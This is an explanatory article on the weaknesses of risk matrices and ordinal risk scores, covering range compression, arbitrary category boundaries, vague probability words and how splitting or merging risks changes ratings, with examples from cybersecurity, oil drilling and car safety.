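# Flaws of Ordinal Risk Scores and Risk Matrices in Security Decisions

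## Risk matrices and ordinal scores

A risk matrix is a grid that combines two ratings, the likelihood of a harmful event and its severity, into a single risk rating, usually shown as a colour. A security team with forty possible problems and money to fix ten can put all forty on one page, which people can read without statistical training. The ratings (low, medium, high) are ordinal scores, which rank risks but don't show how far apart they are.

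Organisations use risk matrices for terrorism, highway construction, office buildings, climate change and corporate risk in general. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the decision analyst Louis Anthony Cox attributes part of this popularity to national and international standards, such as the US military's Standard 882C. He also found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions. Whether they do depends partly on how much information a word like "high" can convey, an old problem in measurement theory.

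### Four kinds of scale

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the classification of scales that most people still use. He sorted scales by how freely one can change their numbers without losing anything they record. The more freely one can change the numbers, the less they mean. A football club could reshuffle its players' shirt numbers and still tell the players apart. Mineral hardness numbers have to stay in order, but any other rising series would work as well as 1 to 10.

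| Scale | Example | What the numbers support | Changes that lose nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Shirt numbers of football players | Same or different; counting cases; the commonest class | Any one-to-one swap |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals, 1 to 10 | All of the above, plus greater or less; medians and percentiles | Any change that keeps the order |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | All of the above, plus comparing differences; means and standard deviations | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant |
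| Ratio | Mass in kilograms | All of the above, plus ratios, such as "twice as heavy" | Multiplying by a positive constant |

An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the scale is a convention (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Measurement in Science*). In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86, and 140 is less than twice 86.

Probability and money both have a true zero, so their values can be compared as ratios. A 20% chance is twice a 10% chance, and a loss of $2 million is four times a loss of $500,000. An assessor who estimates 20% but writes down "medium" has moved from a ratio scale to an ordinal one, and nobody can recover the 20% from the word. Replacing "medium" with a 2 doesn't recover it either. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes such numbers as placeholders for the class labels.

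Scholars disagree about how strictly to apply the table. Stevens thought that means of ordinal data were improper but allowed them a "pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to useful results. He added that they go wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that users of the typology never dealt with its early critics and ignore decades of work in data analysis. The case against ordinal risk scores needs only a test of whether the conclusion changes when someone renumbers the categories in the same order, so it doesn't require treating the typology as a set of rules. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, a low and a high have the same average as two mediums. If they count as 1, 2 and 10, the low and the high average 5.5, while the two mediums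 still average 2.

### Building a small matrix

Suppose a company rates the likelihood and severity of its security risks for the coming year. It calls a likelihood "low" if it is below 10%, "medium" from 10% up to 50%, and "high" at 50% or more. It rates severity by the cost of the event: below $100,000 is low, from $100,000 up to $1 million is medium, and $1 million or more is high. These boundaries are invented for the example, but real ones often have little more justification. JPT's *Risk management*, an article for petroleum engineers, reports that no scientific method exists for designing the ranges and that many practitioners copy them from company documents.

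Next come the colours. In the practice that JPT describes, green means acceptable, yellow means monitor and reduce if possible, and red means unacceptable, so that someone must act. The company fills in its nine cells:

| | Low likelihood (under 10%) | Medium likelihood (10% to 50%) | High likelihood (50% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High severity ($1 million or more)** | Yellow | Red | Red |
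| **Medium severity ($100,000 to $1 million)** | Green | Yellow | Red |
| **Low severity (under $100,000)** | Green | Green | Yellow |

The company then places its risks on the matrix. One is payment fraud, in which a criminal uses a forged email to trick the accounts department into sending money. The security team estimates a 60% chance and a cost of $50,000, which is high likelihood and low severity, so the risk is yellow. Another is ransomware, malicious software that locks a company's files until the company pays. The team estimates a 20% chance and a cost of $2 million, which is medium likelihood and high severity, so this risk is red. The company works on ransomware first and monitors the fraud risk.

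Most teams would skip the percentages and choose the words directly, from experience. Many also put a number in each cell. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army grid that scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 4. Each cell's value is 0.4 times the likelihood score plus 0.6 times the severity score. An "almost certain" and "serious" event gets 3.8, and a "highly likely" and "catastrophic" one gets 4.0. Both cells are red. Wall found no stated reason for the coding or the weights.

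### What the colours are supposed to track

The usual measure is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the loss. For the payment fraud that is 0.6 × $50,000 = $30,000, and for the ransomware 0.2 × $2 million = $400,000. The matrix put the two risks in the right order, but its colours don't show that the expected loss from ransomware is about thirteen times as large.

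The US National Institute of Standards and Technology does a similar calculation in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (enterprise risk management, 2025). In its example, a company polls its security leaders about an attack on its payroll system. They put the chance between 50% and 70%, with a mean of 60%, and the loss between $1.7 million and $2.4 million, most likely $2 million. The company multiplies 0.6 by $2 million and enters $1.2 million in its risk register. It could also multiply the range of losses by 0.6 and enter $1.02 million to $1.44 million.

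For events that can happen more than once a year, frequency replaces probability, and multiplying it by the loss per event gives an annual loss. NIST warns that a moderate event every week may outweigh a rare major one. For example, losing $5,000 a week adds up to $260,000 a year, while a $2 million disaster once in twenty years averages $100,000 a year.

A sensible person might want to track more than expected loss. A 50% chance of losing $100,000 and a 0.5% chance of losing $10 million both have an expected loss of $50,000, but a company with $5 million in the bank would survive the first loss and not the second. Wall argues along these lines that judging the size of a risk always requires a payoff function, which states how much the decision-maker minds each outcome, as well as the probabilities and outcomes themselves.

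The function that Wall favours comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose under risk. It values a loss of size L at −λL^γ, where λ is a constant above 1 that makes losses weigh more than gains, and γ lies between about 0.5 and 0.8. With γ at 0.7, a loss a hundred times larger feels only about 25 times as bad, so the rare $10 million loss counts for a quarter as much as the common $100,000 one. A board that fears ruin gives large losses more than proportional weight. With an exponent of 1.5, the rare loss would count ten times as much as the common one.

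"Averse to losses" and "averse to large losses" are different attitudes, and they can change a ranking in opposite ways. Wall concludes that colours the decision-maker didn't choose are meaningless. That seems too strong for a company that faces many small, independent losses, since over the years it will pay roughly their expected total whatever its attitude to risk. The conclusion is more reasonable for losses that could end the company. In both cases the calculation needs probabilities and amounts, and "medium" is a coarse input whichever payoff function is used.

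### Ratings in current security practice

NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* rates likelihood and impact on the same five-word scale, from "very low" to "very high". Each word corresponds to a band on a hundred-point scale and to a single number. "Moderate", for example, is 21 to 79, or 5. A five-by-five table then combines the two ratings, so that moderate likelihood and high impact make a moderate risk. According to a footnote, "likelihood" here is only a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement, so its bands are not percentages. The guide presents its tables as examples that organisations can adapt or leave alone.

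Software developers often encounter the risk rating method of OWASP, a non-profit foundation for application security. The method defines risk as likelihood × impact. The tester scores eight factors from 0 to 9, such as the attackers' skill and how easily they could find the flaw, and averages them to get the likelihood. Averages below 3 are low, those from 3 to below 6 are medium, and the rest are high. In OWASP's own example, the eight scores average 4.375, a medium likelihood. The technical impact averages 7.25, which is high, and the two ratings combine in a three-by-three grid to give a high severity. The business impact of the same flaw averages only 2.25, which would make the severity low. OWASP prefers the business figure when the tester has one. In a disclaimer at the top of the method's page, OWASP now mentions long debate over the method and recommends more established ones. The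 first one listed is the NIST guide, which has its own five-step ordinal scales.

Governments rate national risks in much the same way. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of its National Security Risk Assessment, covers the likelihood and impact of a broad range of dangers. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for an earlier edition, describes a matrix with impact scores from 1 to 5 on a logarithmic scale, so that each step up multiplies the harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the register gives a destructive cyber-attack on a water company a likelihood of 5% to 25% and a "moderate" impact. Local planners use similar ratings, and Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF CRR Matrix* (2025) lists five likelihood bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. Published bands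 like these are better than words alone because a reader can at least recover a range from the rating.

In its 2025 guidance, NIST accepts both qualitative and quantitative descriptions of risk, and it recommends qualitative decisions informed by numbers where a purely quantitative decision isn't possible. The FAIR Institute, which campaigns for measuring cyber risk in money, commented on the drafts in *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk*, asking NIST to encourage quantification more strongly wherever it is possible.

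### The critique since 2005

The modern argument against such ratings began with Cox, Babayev and Huber (2005), who compared qualitative and quantitative assessments of the risks from giving antimicrobial drugs to livestock in *Some Limitations of Qualitative Risk Rating Systems*. They showed that rating systems with features common in real guidance documents can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and can give the same label, often the most severe one, to risks that differ by many orders of magnitude. Where most risks are small and a few are large, the ratings may be useless to a decision-maker because they can fail to identify the large ones. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* applied the argument to terrorism and advised against ranking threats this way.

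Cox turned to the matrix itself in 2008 and made four charges:

- Poor resolution: a typical matrix can put only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards in the right order without ambiguity, perhaps under 10%, and it can give one rating to risks of very different size.
- Errors: a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk, and where frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, its advice can be worse than a random choice.
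- Poor allocation of resources: the categories don't contain what a manager needs in order to divide a budget among countermeasures.
- Ambiguous inputs and outputs: nobody can categorise the severity of an uncertain consequence objectively, so two people may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

The first three claims concern what information a grid can preserve, and Cox supports them with mathematics. The fourth is partly about people. The "worse than random" result holds only under its stated condition, but security teams can't dismiss it, because nuisance attacks tend to be common and ruinous ones rare.

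Douglas Hubbard, a management consultant, brought the case against scoring methods to a wider audience in *The Failure of Risk Management* (2009). *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a summary of Hubbard's argument by the blogger eight2late, stresses that many standards and certification schemes endorse these methods. Hubbard and Richard Seiersen, a security executive, then applied the argument to computer security in *How to measure anything in cybersecurity risk* (2016; second edition 2023), which proposes replacing the scores with probabilities and sums of money.

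Critics of risk matrices disagree about whether to abandon them. Krisper, who builds on both Cox and Hubbard, lists 24 problems and recommends giving matrices up altogether. In 2008, Cox more mildly advised using them with caution and explaining the judgements built into them. According to Wall, defenders mostly answer that they have no choice because the data needed for anything better are scarce or don't exist. Wall replies that the experts who now fill in the matrices would be better employed helping to build a quantitative model.

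## Range compression

Range compression means giving the same rating to risks of very different size. The small company's three-by-three matrix does this in its middle cell, which holds every risk with a likelihood from 10% up to 50% and a cost from $100,000 up to $1 million. Suppose the company faces a 12% chance of losing $120,000 through a stolen laptop and a 45% chance of losing $900,000 through an outage at a supplier. The matrix rates both risks yellow, although the expected loss is $14,400 for the first and $405,000 for the second, about 28 times as much.

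Even if the company knew all four numbers exactly, the two risks would still be yellow. Compression therefore differs from measurement error, which is the gap between an estimate and the true value, as when the team estimates 20% and the true chance is 35%. It also differs from uncertainty, which is the spread of values the team considers possible, say 15% to 40%. Better data can reduce error and uncertainty, but the compression remains as long as the team passes on only the category.

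### How much one cell can hide

If a cell's likelihood category spans a factor of a and its severity category spans a factor of b, the largest expected loss in the cell is ab times the smallest. A cell with lowest probability p and lowest severity s has highest values of ap and bs, so its expected loss ranges from ps to abps. When both categories span a factor of ten, the largest expected loss is 100 times the smallest.

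The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance for defence projects, also states that risk varies by a factor of 100 across one cell where the axes have numbers, because neighbouring bands typically differ by a factor of ten. One of its sample likelihood bands runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year, and one of its sample severity bands runs from 1 to 10 casualties (deaths plus injuries, weighted by seriousness). A hazard in the cell where these bands meet could cause anywhere from an average of one casualty per 100,000 years to one per 1,000 years.

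Narrower bands reduce the range of expected loss within a cell. The middle likelihood bands that Staffordshire Prepared uses each span a factor of five, so with tenfold severity bands, expected loss within a cell would vary by up to a factor of 50. But a colour usually covers several cells. On a grid with tenfold bands, all the cells on one falling diagonal cover the same hundredfold range of expected loss. A colour that spans two neighbouring diagonals covers a factor of 1,000, and one that spans three covers a factor of 10,000.

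These are the extremes, between opposite corners of a cell. If risks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across a cell that spans a factor of ten on each axis, half of all pairs differ by less than a factor of about 2.5, and one pair in twelve differs by more than a factor of ten. This may be precise enough for a rough grouping.

Bands of equal width compress unevenly. On a likelihood scale with steps of 20 percentage points, the top band spans a factor of only 1.25, while the bottom band groups a 19% chance with a one-in-a-million chance. Separating the low values with equal steps takes too many levels to manage. Krisper notes that covering 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1 would take 1,000 levels, whereas a logarithmic scale needs about four. *Improving risk matrices* (2012) describes how to build a matrix with logarithmic axes, which eases some of the known problems. These axes make the compression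 roughly equal across cells, except at the ends of the scale.

### Categories with no upper limit

Severity scales often end in a category such as "$1 million or more". The factor b then has no limit, and neither does the range of expected loss in the cell.

*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, uses a six-by-six matrix from the oil industry that labels every loss above $20 million "catastrophic" and scores it 6. A loss of $50 billion, on the scale of BP's loss from the Macondo blowout, gets the same score as one of just over $20 million, although it is about 2,500 times as large. In the paper's drilling example, a well-control problem has a 10% chance and would cost $5 million to $20 million, while a blowout has a 5% chance and would cost more than $20 million. The matrix colors both risks yellow. The expected loss is between $500,000 and $2 million for the well-control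 problem and more than $1 million for the blowout, but a $50 billion blowout would raise the latter to $2.5 billion. Every matrix that Thomas and colleagues reviewed had an open-ended top category for severity.

They also measure the distortion with a "lie factor", adapted from a test for misleading charts, which divides the relative rise in the real quantity by the relative rise in the score. From the third severity category to the fourth, the midpoint rises 380%, from $625,000 to $3 million, while the score rises 33%, from 3 to 4, so the lie factor is 11.4. A category with no upper limit makes the factor infinite, so they excluded the top category when they calculated averages for nine published papers. The average for one axis still reached 5,935. The factor measures how misleading the scores are only for readers who take them as amounts. A reader who treats 3 and 4 as names of bands,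 and knows the bands, isn't misled about the step between them, but still can't tell $20 million from $50 billion when both get the same score.

National risk registers have this problem too. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the top impact score, 5 ("catastrophic"), to a pandemic, a national power outage and a failure of the water supply. The score alone doesn't show whether an event would kill a few thousand people or as many as Covid-19, which The Record links to more than 200,000 UK deaths. This edition raised the water risk to 5 after analysts found much worse effects on essential services than they had expected. The score would stay at 5 even if they found effects ten times worse.

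The guide also describes its scenarios, so a planner who reads them learns more than the scores can convey. The pandemic scenario, for example, assumes that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. Printing the estimated harm next to each rating would remove the problem, whereas adding a sixth category would only move it higher up the scale.

### How many pairs a small matrix can order

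Compression also limits how often a matrix can distinguish two risks. Cox examined this with the smallest useful grid, a two-by-two matrix, and Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the case for project managers. Probability and severity both range from 0 to 1, where a severity of 1 is the worst possible loss, and each axis is divided into two categories at 0.5. Hazards are spread evenly over the square, so a hazard's probability is independent of its severity.

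The low-low cell is green and the high-high cell is red, and a random hazard has a 1/4 chance of landing in each. The other two cells are yellow and together have a chance of 1/2. For two hazards picked at random, the possibilities are:

| Colours of the two hazards | Chance | What the colours reveal about their order |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 3/8 | Nothing |
| One red, one green | 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/8 | The red one is larger, with certainty |
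| One yellow, the other red or green | 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2 | An order that may be wrong |

A red hazard always has a higher expected loss than a green one, because a red hazard's expected loss is at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and no green hazard can exceed that. Yellow hazards overlap with both in expected loss. For example, a yellow hazard with a probability of 0.9 and a severity of 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.36, while a red one with 0.55 on both axes has only about 0.30.

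Under the same assumptions, the colours put about 2% of yellow-red pairs and about 17% of green-yellow pairs in the wrong order. Over all pairs, they give the right order about 58% of the time, the wrong order about 5% of the time, and no order the remaining 37.5% of the time. This small matrix is therefore much better than useless, but mostly because hazards fall evenly over the square.

This grid orders 1/8 of pairs, or 12.5%, with certainty. That is close to Cox's "fewer than 10%" for typical matrices but doesn't establish it, because the figure depends on the shares of green and red hazards. If a share g of hazards is green, a share r is red, and every red hazard is larger than every green one, the colours order 2gr of all pairs with certainty. With 60% green and 8% red, that is 9.6%. With 80% yellow and 10% each of green and red, it is 2%. But a three-by-three grid with equal bands,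 evenly spread hazards and the company's colours reaches 2 × 1/3 × 1/3, about 22%. "Fewer than 10%" is therefore plausible for many real lists of risks but doesn't hold for every matrix.

Real ratings also tend to bunch together. According to eight2late, Hubbard found that 75% of responses on five-point scales were a 3 or a 4. If those two scores split the 75% evenly and the other three split the rest evenly, two randomly chosen ratings match about 30% of the time, compared with 20% if people used all five scores equally. Thomas and colleagues looked for the same habit in six oil-industry papers that each listed more than 15 outcomes, and found that 83% of the probability scores and 52% of the consequence scores were in the middle of the scale.

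When most answers on a five-point scale are 3 or 4, the cause may be centring bias, people's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. The risks themselves may also partly explain the pattern, since people are unlikely to bring trivial problems to a risk workshop. We can't distinguish these explanations without the underlying quantities. Either way, the scale separates risks less well than its five points suggest.

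### Coarse categories for coarse knowledge

Defenders of matrices can reasonably reply that a security team rarely knows the chance of a break-in precisely enough to call it 23%. If the team knows only that the chance is neither very low nor very high, "medium" seems more honest than a two-digit number. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* states that more categories raise the resolution of an assessment but can lower confidence in the final estimate when data are limited or uncertainty is high.

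To avoid the false precision of "23%", a team can write a range such as "15% to 40%", which conveys both the team's knowledge and its uncertainty. Writing "medium" instead replaces that range with the category's own, 10% to 50%. A second team that has narrowed the chance to between 20% and 25% also has to report "medium", so its extra knowledge is lost. A third team, which thinks the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 60%, has to pick one of three categories and will probably pick "medium" as well, which makes it look more certain than it is. A category can't express uncertainty narrower or wider than its own range, which Krisper lists as a separate problem closely related to range compression.

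Ranges can also help rank risks that the matrix rates the same. Suppose the company puts the chance of a data leak at 15% to 40% and its cost at $300,000 to $600,000. The expected loss is then between $45,000 and $240,000. For a defaced website, it estimates a chance of 12% to 15% and a cost of $100,000 to $150,000, so the expected loss is between $12,000 and $22,500. Although the company is quite unsure about the leak, the leak is certainly the larger risk if the ranges are right. On the matrix, both are medium likelihood and medium severity, so the company can't rank them.

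Ranges often overlap, and then they don't show which risk is larger either, but they do show how large the overlap is and which estimate would be worth improving. A probability distribution also states how likely each value in the range is, so the team can calculate the chance that one risk is larger than the other. Teams that want to keep the grid can draw each risk with error bars instead of as a single point, as the UK Ministry of Defence suggests. This can help senior managers understand how uncertain the estimates are.

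People can give bad ranges, and a range from someone who is overconfident is another form of false precision. This is a serious concern about the estimates, but it isn't a reason to prefer "medium". Choosing that word relies on the same judgement, and nobody can later check the word against events as they could check a range.

The objection is strongest when the decision needs only a coarse answer. Early in a project, a team may have hundreds of possible problems and only an afternoon to decide which ones to study. The Ministry of Defence recommends the matrix for this kind of "coarse sift", followed by more detailed analysis of the significant issues. It advises against using the matrix to check whether a project has met a numerical risk target, or as the only method for complex or high-consequence issues. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026)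 recommends risk matrices to agency leaders with fewer caveats, as "simple but valuable tools" for setting priorities.

A sift works if the differences that matter are larger than those possible within a single cell. With tenfold bands on both axes, two risks whose expected losses differ by more than a factor of 100 can't share a cell unless it is open-ended. It also has to be safe to drop the risks with the lowest rating. In the company's matrix, no green risk can have an expected loss of more than $100,000 (a 10% chance of losing $1 million), so the company can set green risks aside if it can accept an expected loss of that size from each. It should still count them, because the expected losses from thirty green risks could total almost $3 million, and the Ministry of Defence warns that matrices present issues one at a time and don't show the total. Anything in an open-ended category needs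 a closer look, whatever its colour.

Whether compression matters depends on the price of the fix. Expected losses in the company's middle cell run from $10,000 to $500,000. If a $5,000 fix would remove any one of these risks, the company should buy it without needing to know more. If the fix costs $100,000, it is worth buying for the supplier outage but not for the stolen laptop, though both are rated yellow.

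## Arbitrary category boundaries

The company's matrix also puts risks of nearly the same size in different categories. Suppose two problems would each cost $500,000, and one has a 49% chance of happening and the other a 51% chance. The expected losses, $245,000 and $255,000, differ by about 4%, but the first risk is yellow and the second is red. The company monitors the first and has to act on the second because whoever designed the matrix chose 50% as the lower edge of "high".

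Besides the position of a boundary, a rating can depend on what "high" means, which people may disagree about, and on how much the team decides to count as a single risk before it rates anything. These problems need separate remedies, because even if everyone agrees that "high" starts at 50%, the two risks above still get different colours.

### Moving the boundaries

Thomas and colleagues tested how much a ranking depends on the widths of the categories. They used the three risks from their drilling example: the well-control problem (10% chance, $12.5 million cost), the blowout (5%, $50 million) and a severe loss of drilling fluid (40%, $3 million). Each cost is the midpoint of a range, with an assumed upper limit of $80 million for the blowout. The expected losses are $1.2 million for the fluid loss, $1.25 million for well control and $2.5 million for the blowout, which is about twice either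 of the others.

Each risk gets a score from 1 to 6 for likelihood and another for severity, and the product of the two sets its priority. Thomas and colleagues kept the lowest likelihood category at 1% or less and made each later boundary n times the one before it, so that the boundaries fell at 1%, n%, n²%, n³% and n⁴%. They then varied n from 2 to about 3 and left the severity categories and the risks alone. Three of the settings they report give these priorities:

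| Multiplier n | Second and third boundaries above 1% | Fluid loss (40%) | Well control (10%) | Blowout (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 4.6% and 9.9% | 6 × 4 = 24, joint second | 5 × 5 = 25, first | 4 × 6 = 24, joint second |
| 2.20 | 4.8% and 10.6% | 6 × 4 = 24, joint first | 4 × 5 = 20, third | 4 × 6 = 24, joint first |
| 2.25 | 5.1% and 11.4% | 6 × 4 = 24, first | 4 × 5 = 20, second | 3 × 6 = 18, third |

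The well is the same in each row, but the rankings change because the category boundaries move. Between the first row and the second, a boundary moves past 10% and the well-control problem drops from first place to last. Between the second and the third, another boundary moves past 5% and the blowout drops from joint first to last.

When Thomas and colleagues varied the widths of the severity categories instead, the risks stayed in the same order (fluid loss, well control, blowout), but this is the reverse of their order by expected loss. When the scores ran from 6 down to 1, changing the widths on either axis altered the ranking.

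The test has only three risks, too few to show how often this happens. Two of them have almost equal expected losses, so swapping those two would do little harm. Multiplying the scores also exaggerates the effect, since one step in likelihood changes the blowout's total by six points. Still, borderline cases are probably common in practice, because people tend to estimate in round numbers and designers tend to set category boundaries at them. An estimate of "about 10%", for example, falls on the edge of the company's "low" category.

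Designers also choose very different category widths. In the oil-industry papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, the third likelihood category covers from 0.9% to 18% of the scale. One paper defines "frequent" as more than once a year, and another as more than once in ten years. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a talk by Thomas's co-author Reidar Bratvold, who pointed out that the standards bodies recommending matrices don't discuss this sensitivity.

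A designer can at least space the categories sensibly. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* describes a matrix whose cells get bigger as the risk increases, a shape the UK used in its 2020 National Risk Register. In a study, people using it correctly answered 11 of 18 questions comparing risks. This spacing makes a matrix easier to read, but the designer still has to choose where to put the boundaries. The categories in the drilling test also grew by a constant multiple, and the ranking depended on which multiple the designer chose.

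Some practitioners adjust the matrix when its results look wrong. *Pitfalls of Using the Wrong Risk Matrix in PHA and LOPA*, which concerns two methods of studying industrial hazards, reports that analysts several times had to ask a company's management to revise its matrix to avoid unintended decisions. The revisions may well have been improvements, but if people move the boundaries until the results look right, their own judgement of the risks determines the results and the matrix adds little.

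### One exposure class in a car-safety standard

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, shows how much one borderline rating can matter. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). Exposure measures how often drivers meet the situation in which a fault would be dangerous. Events rated C3 are the hardest for the people involved to control.

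As *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains, the three class numbers add up to an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, and 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Events with lower totals get no ASIL, only the label "quality management". Under the scheme in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), engineers don't have to formulate a safety goal for those events. With severity and controllability at their worst, exposure alone decides the level:

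| Exposure class | How often drivers meet the situation | Level with S3 and C3 |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Less than once a year, for the great majority of drivers | ASIL A |
| E2 | A few times a year, for the great majority of drivers | ASIL B |
| E3 | Once a month or more, for an average driver | ASIL C |
| E4 | On almost every drive, on average | ASIL D |

Suppose a braking fault is dangerous only on snow, and drivers in the target market meet snow about eight times a year. That falls between the standard's annex descriptions of E2 ("a few times" a year) and E3 (once a month). Krisper quotes these descriptions and asks whether the border lies at six times a year and how large a "great majority" has to be. The annex doesn't define either threshold. The braking system needs ASIL B if the engineers choose E2 and ASIL C if they choose E3.

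Texas Instruments lists the levels' hardware requirements. From B to C, the required coverage of single faults rises from 90% to 97%, and that of latent faults from 60% to 80%. From C to D, the permitted rate of random hardware failures falls from one in 10 million hours to one in 100 million. According to Krisper, development effort halves when a borderline rating drops from D to C.

Engineers can also measure exposure either by how often a situation occurs or by its share of operating time. Kugler Maag recommends frequency for faults that matter only in certain situations, such as an airbag that fails in a collision, and duration for faults with an immediate effect, such as headlights that go out at night. A brief situation that arises on most drives, such as joining a motorway, could score high by frequency and low by duration. Krisper warns that switching from one measure to the other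 can change the class entirely.

The car industry partly addresses this problem with standard tables, such as those of the German Association of the Automotive Industry, which give engineers the exposure class for many driving situations. Shared tables should make two engineers more likely to agree, but they don't explain why the border lies where it does, and engineers must still make many judgements. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) observes that the standard has no truly objective rating method and relies on the skills and mental models of experts.

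### What people take a word to mean

Many scales define their categories only in words. Thomas and colleagues found that 97% of the scores in their 30 papers lacked numerical definitions for at least some categories. The best-known experiments on how people read such words concern the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

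Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some with a changed probability word. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability it was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest values it could mean. A control group saw only the words. A second group could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range beside the word in every sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

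Volunteers read the IPCC's probability terms as much less extreme than the IPCC intended. When the sentences included no numbers, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the upper limit in the IPCC's definition. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

The table of definitions helped a little. For the four main terms, a volunteer's whole range fell within the IPCC's definition in 6.1% of cases in the control group and 13.5% in the group with the table. Putting numbers in the sentence worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the definition from 53% to 41% and the median for "very unlikely" from 33% to 17%. But 17% is outside the definition, even though "less than 10%" or a narrower range was printed beside the word.

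Volunteers didn't always keep the terms in order, which is the most worrying result for an ordinal scale. When the sentences contained no numbers, 64% of volunteers reversed at least one pair of terms, for example by giving "likely" a higher value than "very likely", and 50% still did so when numbers were included. The terms appeared in sentences about different events, so some volunteers' views of those events may have influenced their answers.

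Budescu (2016) reports that in a later study, readers also agreed more closely with the IPCC's definitions, and distinguished the terms more clearly, when they saw words and numbers together. The study covered 24 countries, and Fordham University reports that the combined format doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Even so, Verma, Howgego and Padma report for SciDev.Net that only 40% of people who saw the figures gave percentages that matched the definitions. Budescu again suggested that people's own beliefs had influenced their estimates.

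The position of the definition made a difference in the 2009 experiment, so critics of risk scoring, including Hubbard, are a little too pessimistic when they cite it as evidence that written definitions may not help. The experiment also tested readers, who had to work back from a word to a number, which is harder than looking up the right word after estimating 20%, as an analyst might. But a manager who later reads "medium" in a risk register faces the same task as the volunteers, and an analyst who skips the percentage and picks a word from experience may have a private meaning for it. A company can easily reduce this problem by printing the range beside the word wherever the word appears, and it can avoid the problem by printing the estimate itself.

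### Splitting and merging risks

Even if the company's boundaries are sensible and everyone understands them, the ratings still depend on how the team divides risks into entries on its list. Suppose criminals could steal the company's customer data by ten independent routes, such as a stolen password, an unpatched server or a careless supplier. Each route has an 8% chance of succeeding this year, and each theft would cost $500,000.

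If the team lists "theft of customer data" as one risk, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. The average cost in a year with any theft is about $707,000, because some years would have more than one. The risk has high likelihood and medium severity, so it is red and unacceptable. If the team lists the routes separately, each has low likelihood and medium severity, so the register shows ten green, acceptable risks, even though the total expected loss is $400,000 either way.

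Splitting the damage also lowers the rating. The company's ransomware risk, a 20% chance of losing $2 million, is red. If ten departments each record their share as a 20% chance of losing $200,000, the register has ten yellow risks instead.

Merging has the opposite effect, as the drilling example shows. Thomas and colleagues score the fluid loss 20, the well-control problem 15 and the blowout 12. They treat the outcomes as mutually exclusive, so a team could merge the last two into "loss of control of the well", with a 15% chance and an average cost of $25 million. The merged risk scores 4 × 6 = 24 and ranks first.

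An honest analyst who describes each scenario precisely will produce narrower entries, which have lower probabilities. But managers can also have reasons to choose the boundaries deliberately, splitting a project's risks to get it approved or merging risks to get a bigger budget.

A similar problem arises in car safety. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) analyses a system that takes evasive action in rare emergencies. Because drivers seldom meet each of these scenarios, some get only ASIL A or "quality management", even though the system exists to deal with rare events. The paper concludes that the usual ASIL analysis can't determine the system's safety goals. Grouping similar events and giving the group its highest rating, as *Deriving a representative variant* describes, wouldn't help, because a group of low-rated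 events would still get a low rating.

Expected loss avoids the problem because the parts add up to the whole. Krisper lists a related requirement, subadditivity, which means that the measure of a combined risk should never exceed the sum of the measures of its parts. Colours cannot be added, but a team that wants to keep them can decide in advance what counts as one risk. It should also compare the total for each group of related risks with a limit.

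### Cut-offs for decisions

A defender of matrices can reply that every decision needs a cut-off. The company will either pay for a fix or not, so at some point a slightly larger risk has to get a different answer. Krisper accepts that quantitative methods also need a threshold, and calls it arbitrary. That threshold is the organisation's "risk appetite", the amount of money it could tolerate losing at, say, a 10% or a 50% probability. Setting it still takes judgement, but the judgement is about what the organisation can bear, and its directors can debate it in those terms.

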